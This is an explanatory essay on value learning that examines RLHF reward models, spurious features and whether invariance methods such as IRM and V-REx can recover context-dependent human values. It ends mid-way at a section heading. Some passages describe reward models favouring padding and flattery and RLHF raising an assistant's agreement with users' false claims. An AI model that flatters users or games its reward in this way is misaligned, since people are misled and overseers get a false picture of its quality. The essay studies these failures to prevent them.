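# Context-dependent human values and the limits of invariance-based value learning

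## What invariance-based value learning assumes about people

Value learning means inferring what people value from their choices, ratings or statements, so that an AI system can act on it. The *Value Learning* reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong traces the proposal to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Dewey objected to plain reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, because the system may find ways to collect it that have little to do with what its designers meant it to represent. He proposed instead an agent that starts out unsure what to value. It considers a pool of possible utility functions (rules that assign a number to each outcome), gives each a probability based on its history, and picks actions by their expected value across the pool. The entry also cautions that human values are somewhat changeable and that advanced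 AI could itself affect them.

Most value learning in practice is narrower. People compare pairs of answers from a chat assistant, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will pick. The second model can easily learn the wrong patterns, because people's approval correlates with many things that are not their reasons for approving. One proposed remedy is to gather judgements in several settings and keep only the patterns that hold in all of them. This remedy comes from work on image recognition and causal inference, and it assumes that something in the way people value things stays the same across settings.

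### How a reward model learns the wrong reasons

The usual procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators see a prompt and two responses and say which response they prefer. Developers then train a reward model, which gives every response a score, and finally they train the assistant to produce responses that score highly. The link between scores and choices is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

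$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives it an 88 per cent chance. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

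Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. Widening the gap between the two scores lowers this loss by the same amount, whatever property of the text produced the gap. If people prefer careful answers and careful answers tend to be long, then length predicts which response they choose, and length is much easier to detect than care. A feature like length that correlates with human approval in the data, but isn't a reason for it, is a spurious feature.

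*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) traced such features from training data to reward models. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set, when only one of the two responses had a list, annotators picked it 65.5 per cent of the time. For technical jargon the figure was only 54.4 per cent. The researchers then used a language model to rewrite responses, exaggerating one feature at a time while leaving the rest roughly unchanged, and collected preferences between the paired responses from both reward models and people. The reward models favoured the list version in 89.5 per cent of pairs and the padded version in 60.1 per cent. Averaged over five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the models' choice went against the human majority about 39 per cent of the time, and for jargon and vagueness more than half the time.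 Having more of a feature correlated positively with the reward models' preferences (+0.36 on average) and weakly negatively with human preferences (−0.12). The exact sizes deserve little weight, because the exaggerated versions were machine-written and people judged only a hundred pairs per feature, but the difference in sign is harder to attribute to the set-up.

Flattery is a more awkward case, because here the annotators themselves supply some of the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of human preference data in which responses that matched the user's views were more likely to win. How a tilt like that ends up in an assistant's behaviour is the subject of a formal analysis by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In idealised form, the last stage of RLHF reweights the assistant's original distribution over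 responses:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means harder optimisation. Suppose the original assistant goes along with a user's false claim half the time, and suppose agreeing answers score exactly one point more than correcting ones. At $\beta = 1$ the assistant agrees 73 per cent of the time, and at $\beta = 3$ about 95 per cent. An assistant that almost never agreed to begin with hardly moves. In general, under light optimisation, agreement rises when agreeing answers have the higher average score, and Shapira and colleagues trace that gap back to the annotators' bias. Optimisation can enlarge the bias, they argue, but it does not create it.

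Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not remove spurious correlations. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes error that shrinks with more data from error contained in the data themselves, and places spurious correlations in the second group. If annotators like flattery, collecting more of their comparisons only measures that preference more precisely.

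Simply penalising length is not a reliable way to correct a reward model. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), part of the correlation between reward and length is legitimate, since longer answers sometimes contain more information. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length biases in every reward model it tested, but not all in the same direction. Some models whose training data had been curated against wordiness scored concise wrong answers above correct ones. The designer therefore needs a way to tell which part of a pattern reflects people's reasons, and invariance methods are meant to learn this from the data.

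### Cows, camels and environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) opens with a thought experiment about a network trained to tell pictures of cows from pictures of camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can achieve low error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

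A single set of pictures can't show that the grass is irrelevant, but pictures from different places can help. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and 80 per cent of the cows stand on grass in one and 90 per cent in the other. The link between cow and grass is strong in both countries but varies in strength, while the link between the animal's shape and the word "cow" stays the same. The common practice of shuffling all the data together before training discards this information. Arjovsky and colleagues propose keeping the data separated by environment, meaning the setting in which they were collected, such as a country, an annotator pool or a type of task. An invariance constraint is a training rule that penalises a model for relying on patterns that differ between environments or, in a variant described below, for changing its score when a chosen feature changes.

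The statistical idea is a few years older. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a fact about causes. Take a target $Y$ and the full set $S^*$ of its direct causes among the measured variables. If the environments differ only because something has disturbed the other variables, then the relation

$$Y^e = g(X^e_{S^*}, \varepsilon^e)$$

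holds in every environment $e$ with the same function $g$ and the same distribution of the noise $\varepsilon$. Invariant causal prediction runs this backwards. It goes through the possible sets of variables, tests for each whether its relation to $Y$ looks the same in all environments, and reports only the variables that appear in every set that passes. In one of their examples from yeast genetics, the activity of a certain gene varied much more when experimenters had knocked out other genes than when they had not. Once the researchers took account of the activity of one particular second gene, the difference was no longer significant, so the second gene counts as a plausible cause. The method is cautious. Where the environments are too alike to settle the matter, it names few causes or none.

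For value learning, the most important condition in the theory is that the environments may disturb anything except $Y$ itself. In genetics, an experimenter can often check that no intervention touched the target gene. When $Y$ is a human judgement, this condition means that moving from one country or task to another may change what people are looking at, but not how they judge it.

### One predictor for every environment

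Invariant causal prediction needs a list of named variables, and a photograph or a paragraph does not come with one. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) drops that requirement. It looks for a representation $\Phi$, a way of summarising the input, such that one and the same predictor $w$ on top of $\Phi$ is optimal in every environment at once. With the usual measures of error this means

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

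for any two environments $e$ and $e'$ and every value $h$ of the summary that occurs in both. Two cases with the same summary must receive the same label on average, wherever they come from. In practice one minimises the total error plus a penalty, which measures how far the error in each environment could still fall if one rescaled the predictor for that environment alone.

The first example in Arjovsky and colleagues shows what this buys and what it costs. Three quantities arise in order:

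$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0,1).$$

To give the letters some meaning, let $X_1$ be the soundness of an answer on a website, $Y$ the score that a reader gives it, and $X_2$ the size of a badge that the site awards on the strength of the score. The task is to predict $Y$. There are two environments, with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. Least squares on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1. On $X_2$ alone it gives $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac12)$. On both together it gives $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ for $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ for $X_2$. In numbers:

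| Features used | Coefficients at σ² = 10 | Coefficients at σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on soundness has the same coefficient in both environments, so IRM selects it. On the training data, its mean squared error is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while both regressions that use the badge get below 1. The badge improves predictions only while the site awards badges in the same way. If someone sets every $X_2$ to a million, the predictions that use it become absurd, but the prediction from $X_1$ does not change. A system that optimises against the learned score intervenes in a similar way, since it will produce badges if the score tracks them.

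The example also shows why IRM asks only that the averages agree. The noise in $Y$ is larger in the second environment, so invariant causal prediction, which wants the whole distribution of errors to match, would reject the correct variable. For human ratings the looser demand is the sensible one. One pool of annotators may be more careless than another and still, on average, respond to the same things. (A predictor that ignores the input altogether would be invariant too, which is why the error term has to stay in the objective.)

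Arjovsky and colleagues tested the idea by training models to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, with the digits coloured red or green and a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Colour agreed with the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other, and 10 per cent in the test. Ordinary training reached 87.4 per cent accuracy on the training environments but 17.1 per cent on the test, much worse than guessing. IRM reached 70.8 per cent in training and 66.9 per cent on the test, and no model that ignores colour could beat 75 per cent. The gain is large, but IRM needs the relationship between a digit's shape and its label to be the same in every environment, and the experimenters had programmed it to be, random flips included.

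Someone also has to choose the environments. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) point out in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* that this choice implicitly defines the variation to which the model should become invariant. (They also note that in a careful comparison on image tasks, no invariant method consistently beat ordinary training.) Dividing pictures of cows by country is harmless. But if the data are judgements about how bluntly a doctor should speak to a patient, dividing them by country makes the learner discount whatever varies by country.

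### Equal error, and scores that do not move

The word "invariance" has at least two further technical senses in this literature, and they can disagree with IRM about the same data. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, ask for equal error in every environment. Their method, V-REx, minimises

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\{R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\}\big) + \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta),$$

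where $R_e(\theta)$ is the average error (the "risk") of a model with parameters $\theta$ in environment $e$, and $\beta$ sets the price of inequality. The reasoning is that a model that leans on a shaky pattern will do better where the pattern happens to be strong, so unequal errors betray it. To even things out the method may raise the error where the model was doing best. It has the merit of also guarding against shifts in which kinds of cases turn up, where IRM offers no protection.

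V-REx is vulnerable to differences in noise between environments. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that its penalty does not distinguish a model that fits badly from data that are harder to predict. In the website example, predicting $Y$ from soundness gives errors of 10 and 20, a variance of 25. Setting the prediction equal to $X_2$, the badge, gives an error of exactly 1 in both environments, and a variance of zero. V-REx therefore ranks the badge above soundness, whatever the value of $\beta$. A designer who splits preference data into a careful annotator pool and a hurried one creates this kind of difference in noise.

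Counterfactual invariance does without a comparison of environments. The designer names a feature $Z$ that should make no difference, and the model satisfies the condition if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

where $X(z)$ is the input as it would have been had the feature taken the value $z$ and all else stayed the same. The definition is due to Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, and Wang and colleagues carry it over to reward models, with $X$ the prompt and response together and $Z$ a feature such as length. Since nobody observes the same response at two lengths with everything else unchanged, training has to enforce a substitute that ordinary data can reveal. The scores of long and short responses should have the same distribution, either overall or separately within the preferred and the rejected ones. Which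 version is right depends on what causes what in the data, and Veitch and colleagues warn that the wrong one may throw away more information than it needs to.

They also acknowledge that no theorem determines $Z$. Their example is a model that predicts how many readers will vote a product review helpful, where the designer worries about the influence of the review's sentiment. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" perhaps ought not to change the prediction. But an enthusiastic customer may write a longer and more detailed review, and the detail does help readers. They write that each analyst has to judge, with a particular use in mind, whether to count that dependence as spurious. This matters even more for a reward model, where choosing $Z$ means claiming that people have no reason to care about it.

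### The annotator who stays the same

Nearly everyone who looks at a picture of a cow labels it "cow", in any country and on any day. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss this kind of labelling in the dialogue between two students, Eric and Irma, that closes their paper. Irma has heard that recognising digits means predicting a cause from its effect, because the writer's intention produced the pixels. Eric disagrees, saying that in most supervised learning a person looks at the input and then labels it, so the input causes the label and the machine's job is to imitate that person. Researchers often ask several people to label each item to make the label more consistent. If the annotation process is "close to deterministic and shared across environments", then predicting annotations is a causal problem and its solution is invariant.

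Irma's reply, which deserves more attention than it gets, is that if that is so, ordinary training will mostly succeed and there is less to worry about. Eric adds that it may still fail when there is too little data, the model is too small, or the environments' inputs do not overlap. Together, these points suggest that invariance methods are useful for value learning only under fairly specific conditions. The annotators must share one way of judging, since otherwise there is no invariant relation to recover, and the data must be sparse or unbalanced enough that ordinary training learns to favour length or flattery instead. Both conditions can hold at once, and the experiments of Bharadwaj and colleagues look like an example, with people mildly averse to padding and models in favour of it. It is unclear whether value judgements in general meet these conditions.

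The first of Eric's two conditions is stronger than the method needs. Arjovsky and colleagues allow the noise in $Y$ to differ between environments, within limits, provided the average label for given causes stays the same, so people can be inconsistent if their judgments average out to the same label everywhere. The method depends instead on the second condition, "shared". The usual precaution of taking the majority label from several annotators does not help meet this condition. A majority of three annotators will be steadier than one person in both Lagos and Oslo, but the two majorities can still respond to different things.

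The assumption that people share the same labelling process is uncontroversial for pictures of cows but disputed for judgements about honesty, risk, loyalty or a good death. It could fail in ordinary ways. Annotators in two societies might weigh the same consideration differently, and one annotator might weigh it differently depending on who is asking and why. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* adds the annotator's own state as another source of bias, distinct from agreement with the user's beliefs. In the terms of Peters and colleagues, each of these is an intervention on $Y$, the only kind their theory rules out.

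Some of these failures matter less than they seem to. A judgement's context is the set of circumstances in which it is made or to which it applies, including who asks, for what purpose, among which options, and in which society. Judgements can differ between contexts while the rule that produces them stays fixed, if the rule takes the context as an input. A person who praises bluntness in a surgeon's report and deplores it at a funeral need not have changed her values. So even a great deal of disagreement between environments does not by itself refute the assumption of a stable mechanism.

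This leaves two questions, and a favourable answer to one does not settle the other. The first is whether human valuing has a stable mechanism, in which the features of a case and its context relate to the judgement in the same way across the settings where the data arise. Veitch and colleagues observe that if a hidden circumstance changes how the remaining features bear on the label, the relation to be learned differs from domain to domain, and learning in one domain for use in another becomes impossible. The second question is whether training under an invariance constraint would find such a mechanism if it exists, or would discard the context that made the judgements correct along with irrelevant cues such as the grass and the badges.

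## What the constraint removes when context changes a value

Human valuing can be stable in one sense and not in another. Across settings, people might reach the same verdicts, give each feature the same weight, follow the same rule for getting from features and context to a verdict, or form their judgements by the same process. These kinds of stability run roughly from the strongest claim to the weakest, and an invariance constraint works better for some than for others.

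### Four levels of stability

A verdict is stable when people judge the same case the same way everywhere. For example, almost anyone will say that a pharmacist who gives a customer the wrong pills has made a serious mistake.

Weights can stay the same even when verdicts change. Suppose two teachers both take off two marks for each spelling mistake, but one passes essays at 50 marks and the other at 60. They disagree about whether an essay with 55 marks should pass, although they weigh spelling equally. This kind of disagreement does not harm a reward model trained on comparisons, because its predictions depend only on differences between scores.

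Most people care how close a household robot gets to the stove while the stove is on, and care less once it is off. The weight they put on distance changes several times a day, but the rule that sets it stays the same. This is an interaction, meaning that context changes how much a feature counts, or whether it counts for or against. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) tested the stove example with 12 participants, who described their preferences in their own words. Seven gave much the same general account, and five described variations of their own. One participant wanted the robot to avoid the space directly above the stove even when it was off. So a rule that mentions context may be stable for each person and still differ between people.

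The process that forms judgements can stay the same when even the rule changes. Someone who moves from Tokyo to New York may come to think it rude to leave a restaurant without tipping. Her rule has changed, but she may have learned both the old and the new one by noticing what the people around her do and what annoys them. Knowing this process is of little use for reward modelling on its own, because predicting what she now thinks about tipping also requires knowing where she has lived.

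If the summary of a case used in invariant risk minimisation (IRM) describes only the response, people's weights have to be stable. If it also describes the context, only the rule relating context to weights has to be stable. Similarly, Arjovsky and colleagues require the average label for given causes to stay the same. Moving from surgeons' reports to funerals changes that average if the causes of a judgement include only the text, but not if they also include the occasion.

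It is hard to tell from data which level one is looking at. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) estimated how much weight users put on concrete features of AI responses, such as length and refusal language. People's weights seemed to differ in lasting ways. The test statistic was at least 15 for each of four features, while data simulated without such differences never gave more than 5.7. But when the researchers randomly split each participant's conversations into two halves and estimated the weights in each, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.021 on average. The reasons that participants reported correlated at between 0.55 and 0.76. The low figure may mostly reflect how little one person's conversations reveal about her weights, and people may repeat themselves when asked for their reasons, so these results don't establish that people have stable reasons but no stable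 weights. Still, a method that has to compare weights between individuals would have very little information to use.

### Blunt feedback for a professional and a mourner

A small example shows what IRM does when a rule is stable and weights are not. A model has to learn how people judge feedback on their writing. Let $x_1$ be the accuracy of the feedback and $x_2$ its bluntness, independent of each other, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Accuracy counts +1 everywhere. Bluntness counts +2 when a professional asks for criticism of a draft, and −1 when a mourner shares a eulogy. People's ratings are then

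$$Y = x_1 + c\,x_2 + \varepsilon, \qquad c = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{for the professional} \\ -1 & \text{for the mourner,}\end{cases}$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and variance 0.25.

Take the two contexts as the two environments, and let the model see only the feedback, not who asked for it. A linear model scores feedback as $a x_1 + b x_2$, and its mean squared error in the context with bluntness weight $c$ is

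$$R_c(a,b) = (a-1)^2 + (b-c)^2 + 0.25.$$

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a linear predictor $v$ is invariant, in the sense that linear IRM uses, exactly when $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$ in every environment $e$. In words, there must be no environment in which scaling the whole predictor slightly up or down would reduce the error. Here $v = (a,b)$ and the gradient is $2(a-1,\; b-c)$, so the two conditions are

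$$a(a-1) + b(b-2) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad a(a-1) + b(b+1) = 0.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $3b = 0$, so bluntness must have weight 0. Then $a$ is either 0 or 1. IRM picks the solution with the lower error, $a = 1$, and so scores feedback by its accuracy alone.

| Model | Weight on bluntness | Error, professional | Error, mourner | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
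| Same score for everything | none | 5.25 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Linear IRM | 0 | 4.25 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| Pooled training, V-REx | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Model told the context | 2 or −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Pooled training, which ignores the division into environments, gives bluntness the average of its two weights, 0.5. V-REx, which penalises unequal errors, also gives 0.5, because the errors are already equal at that weight and the penalty is zero.

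The pooled model has the lowest average error possible without knowing the context. But it does worse on eulogies than a model that gives every piece of feedback the same score, and an assistant trained on the pooled model's scores would become blunter with everyone, including mourners. IRM gives bluntness a weight of 0, so its scores would not make the assistant more or less blunt. This is also a mistake, but arguably a better one if nobody can tell the two contexts apart.

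The constraint harms the professional because it removes all the influence of bluntness, which accounts for about three quarters of the variance in professionals' ratings. Bluntness was the main reason for those ratings, not an accident of the data like the grass behind the cows.

For any two contexts with bluntness weights $c$ and $c'$, the same subtraction gives $(c - c')\,b = 0$, so exact linear IRM gives bluntness weight 0 whenever $c$ and $c'$ differ, even if they have the same sign. If bluntness counted 2 for professionals and 1.9 for mourners, the errors would be 4.25 and 3.86, while a weight of 1.95 would have brought both down to about 0.25. With the penalty that developers use in practice, a difference this small would do less damage unless the penalty were very heavy.

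The full condition, which compares average ratings, has the same problem as the linear version. Accuracy and bluntness have the same distribution in both contexts here, so the averages of $x_1 + 2x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ can agree only if the average bluntness, given the summary, is zero. The summary can therefore record how far a comment's bluntness is from average, but not whether it is above or below, and without that information bluntness cannot improve the prediction.

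### Leaving the context out, or putting it in

The obvious remedy is to tell the model who is asking. Let $s$ be 1 for a professional and −1 for a mourner. One rule then covers everybody:

$$Y = x_1 + (0.5 + 1.5s)\,x_2 + \varepsilon.$$

A model that takes context as an input can learn this rule and reach an error of 0.25 in both contexts, but the constraint does not help it do so. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) explain in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the condition on averages applies only to values of the summary that occur in both environments. If all the professionals are in one environment and all the mourners are in the other, no value of a summary that includes $s$ occurs in both, so every such summary satisfies the condition.

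The constraint also lets through bad context-dependent rules. Suppose the annotators who rated feedback on eulogies were tired and tended to approve of whatever was short. A model could learn that short feedback is good when a mourner asks, and the constraint would allow this as readily as it allows the mourner's dislike of bluntness. The designer ends up with two ordinary models, one per environment, and no protection against spurious features in either. The linear version doesn't help, because a model that fits each environment as well as possible has a gradient of zero in both and so meets the condition automatically.

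So if the designer leaves context out, the constraint removes bluntness, and if the designer puts it in, the constraint removes nothing. (The theory of choice has a parallel problem, since one can explain away any inconsistency by describing the options finely enough.)

The constraint is useful when the same contexts recur in different environments. Suppose two websites, A and B, each serve both professionals and mourners, and each awards a badge whose size is the rating plus some noise, with variance 0.25 on A and 1 on B. For someone who already knows the accuracy, the bluntness and the context, the best weight on the badge is 0.5 on A and 0.2 on B. Using the badge would cut the error from 0.25 to 0.125 on A and 0.2 on B, but a summary that includes it fails the test because the same badge goes with different average ratings on the two sites. A summary made up of only accuracy, bluntness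 and context passes, because professionals judge the same way on both sites, and so do mourners. The constraint therefore removes the badge and keeps bluntness, as the designer wanted.

All this requires a record of the context. Suppose both websites serve both kinds of people but nobody records which users are which, and professionals make up 80 per cent of users on A and 60 per cent on B. Bluntness then has an average weight of 1.4 on A and 0.8 on B. The constraint sets it to 0, even though every user follows the same rule. If the two sites had served the same mix, the constraint would have kept the average weight. Whether it removes bluntness therefore depends on who happened to use which site, not on anyone's values. Pools of annotators often differ in the tasks they see, so this case is probably closer to real preference data than two cleanly separated contexts.

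Arjovsky and colleagues consider getting around missing overlap by assuming that the rule has a simple form. If it is linear, for example, one can estimate it separately in each environment and carry over whatever the estimates have in common. In the feedback example, this would show that accuracy has a weight of 1 in both contexts, but not whether the weight of bluntness changes for a reason or by accident.

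Some recent work on preference data starts from nearly the opposite presumption, that an effect which appears everywhere is suspect. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) sorts responses into topics and measures, within each topic, whether people's choices favour or disfavour a given property of a response. It keeps the effects that have the same sign in two halves of the data. A developer can then see whether a behaviour is "localized to sensible contexts or a spurious global correlate of preferences". IRM, by contrast, keeps only effects that appear everywhere. If annotators in every pool like flattery to the same degree, an invariance constraint will keep flattery. Both presumptions are rules of thumb, and the feedback example shows how badly IRM's can go wrong.

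### What cancels in a comparison

The feedback example used ratings, but reward models learn from comparisons, where the context can drop out. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) work out when it does. They treat preference data like data from a medical trial. The treatment is a prompt and two responses, the outcome is the person's choice, and the aim is to predict what the same person would have chosen if the texts had been different. To make this possible for texts that nobody has judged, they assume that texts affect people only through a limited number of underlying features. Some of these features, such as the topic or the type of task, depend only on the prompt, while others, such as correctness or length, depend on the response.

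Write $q$ for the prompt's features and $t$ for the response's. If their effects simply add up, so that the score is $f(t) + g(q)$, then $g(q)$ is the same for both responses and cancels. A mourner who is kind about all feedback is no problem for a reward model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think that effects rarely add up so neatly. Their example is conciseness. A summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing, but neither should be as short as possible, so they suggest a score of the form $\beta_q (t - \gamma_q)^2$. Here $t$ is the conciseness of the response and $\gamma_q$ is the best level for the task. With $\beta_q$ negative, the score falls as a response moves away from that level. The difference between two responses is then

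$$\beta_q\,(t - t')\,(t + t' - 2\gamma_q),$$

and $\gamma_q$ is still there. The more concise response wins if the average conciseness of the pair is below the best level for the task, and loses if it is above. For a pair whose average falls between the two best levels, people who want a summary will choose the more concise text and people who want a story will choose the other one. Bluntness behaves similarly. The difference between two pieces of feedback is $(x_1 - x_1') + c\,(x_2 - x_2')$, so the context stays in the comparison through $c$.

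A model therefore has to learn how prompt and response combine, and it can learn this only from combinations it has seen. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require every combination of prompt features and response features to have some chance of occurring in the data. If an assistant never says anything blunt about a eulogy, the model can't learn how much mourners mind bluntness, however many comparisons it is trained on.

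Even a rule with fixed weights is harder to learn when some combinations of qualities are rare. In one experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took a public set of responses scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. They labelled each comparison by a fixed rule, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two qualities in training, which is 0.63 in the full dataset. As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent on new examples with the same correlation as in training, but from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent on examples where the correlation was negative. Since the weights were fixed, these losses come from the data alone.

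Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's case study is closer to the professional and the mourner. It uses a well-known dataset in which some annotators judged how helpful responses were and others judged how harmless they were. The first group wrote ordinary requests for help and the second wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, so each objective appeared with only one type of prompt. Synthetic labels from earlier work covered the missing combinations, applying each objective to the other group's prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three reward models, all of which were given the objective. When the training data contained none of the missing combinations, all three models got just under 55 per cent of them right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

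Accuracy on the crossed cases rose as purpose and prompt type became less correlated. The best-performing model had an extra penalty for revealing the objective in its internal summary, and this penalty helped most when the correlation was still strong. It is closely related to an invariance constraint, so the result is some evidence for such constraints, although the penalty helped only once there was some overlap.

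Overlap tends to be missing in ordinary data because people write prompts about what they care about. In another of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples, doctors ask about specialist topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. Lay users ask about other things and would like the jargon less. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting data by assigning prompts and responses to people at random or by deliberately varying particular features. They also note that their conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and that weaker conditions may be enough when the data come from several environments.

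### When IRM misses a stable rule

IRM may not find the rule even if the context is recorded and recurs. Two theoretical papers published within two years of IRM's introduction showed that it can fail even when a stable relation exists and the model could represent it.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model with invariant features, which relate to the label in the same way in every environment, and environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. Even with unlimited data and only linear relationships, IRM recovers the right predictor only if there are more training environments than environmental features. Each environment in effect imposes one equation on the possible blends of environmental features. If there are at least as many features as equations, some blend will relate to the label in the same way in every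 training environment. IRM's constraint does not exclude such a blend, and using it lowers the training error, so IRM includes it in the predictor. A project with annotators in twenty countries has only twenty environments, but wording, layout and tone can correlate with approval in far more than twenty ways.

For non-linear models the result is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training environments and all features elsewhere. It looks almost perfectly invariant in training. Far enough from the training environments, it makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained model in nearly every case, and if the environmental correlations reverse there, it can be wrong almost every time. The proof shows that such a predictor exists but does not show that training would find it. However, the IRM penalty does not steer training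 away from it unless the training environments come close to covering all the possible ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ordinary training should do about as well in that case.

Kamath and colleagues find a different fault, in the linear condition that practical versions of IRM use. In their example, the label is +1 or −1, and one signal differs from it 10 per cent of the time in every environment. A second signal differs from the label 20 per cent of the time in one training environment, 25 per cent in another, and 90 per cent in the test. The test loss is 0.18 for IRM with the full condition and 0.28 for ordinary training. It is 0.38 for linear IRM, which relies on the unstable signal even more than ordinary training does. Adding training environments does not help if the second signal is similarly reliable in all of them.

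The linear condition checks one number per environment, which shows whether rescaling the whole predictor would help, while the full condition checks the average label for every value of the summary. Some predictors therefore pass the weaker check without being invariant, and one of them has the lowest training error. In the feedback example the weaker check was enough, since only two pairs of weights satisfied it. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with the same proportions, linear IRM performed about as well as ordinary training, so it did less damage in practice than the theory predicts.

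They also ask when an invariance that holds in training will hold elsewhere. If the environments vary according to a single, sufficiently regular formula, and there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, two environments are nearly always enough for the full condition. If the pattern of variation can change direction, even infinitely many environments from one region may not be enough. Human contexts do not obviously follow one formula. Suppose a designer collects feedback from architects, lawyers and journalists, who all give bluntness a weight of 2. The constraint will keep bluntness because its weight is the same in all three groups. The resulting model has an error of 9.25 on a eulogy, about four times the error of a model that gives everything the same score.

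In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) examine when IRM is worth using. IRM and ordinary training end up with the same predictor and need similar amounts of data if the average label, given all the inputs, is the same in every environment and every input can occur in every environment. These conditions hold when the rule is stable and the context is recorded and recurs, as long as no input is like the badge. IRM has an advantage when some input is an effect of the label, as the badge is, or shares a hidden cause with it. For linear and polynomial models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM then gets close to the right answer if it has enough environments, while ordinary training stays biased however much data it has. In their experiments with coloured digits, a hidden common cause was hard even for IRM. Its error was 0.45, only slightly better than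 guessing, compared with 0.7 for ordinary training.

This considerably narrows the case for using IRM in value learning. Annotators usually judge finished text, so their judgement seldom causes any of its features. Hidden common causes are more likely. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar document one, the user's purpose, which affects both what people ask and which answer they prefer. But a purpose is also part of the context, and often a good reason for the preference. A designer who uses IRM to remove its influence will lose the professional's preference for blunt criticism along with whatever was spurious.

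## Testing whether judgements survive rewording and repeated questions

Telling a model the context helps only if people who see the same case in the same context judge it the same way. Psychologists and survey researchers have checked this since the 1960s by repeating a question while changing something that should make no difference, such as the date, the wording, the order of the options or the form of the answer. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply such tests to the ratings used to train reward models, and argue that many of those ratings may not express preferences at all.

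If an answer changes while the case and the occasion stay the same, a stable rule can explain the change only if the rule also takes the date or the wording as an input.

### Asking again later

The simplest test is to ask the same person the same question again after a few weeks or months. The political scientist Philip Converse did this with American voters in a 1964 study. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, people's answers at different times correlated only weakly on several political issues, and many people seemed to be answering at random. Converse thought they had no opinion and answered anyway, and such an answer is called a non-attitude. People may give one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the distribution of answers a great deal.

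Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a preference will still sometimes contradict herself, so a changed answer doesn't prove that she had no preference. If she values response A one point more than response B, she picks A 73 per cent of the time, and the chance that she gives the same answer on two occasions is 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61 per cent. With a two-point difference, the chance is 79 per cent. Someone with no preference gives the same answer half the time.

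Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving each annotator at least 15 to 20 repeated items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat so that she can't simply remember her earlier answer. On 20 repeats, an annotator answering at random would be expected to give 10 matching answers, compared with 12 for an annotator with one-point leads and 16 for one with two-point leads, give or take about two. The test can therefore identify annotators who have no clear preference on most items, but it can hardly distinguish a weak preference from no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of the items adds only $250 to an annotation budget of $5,000.

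### Rewording the question

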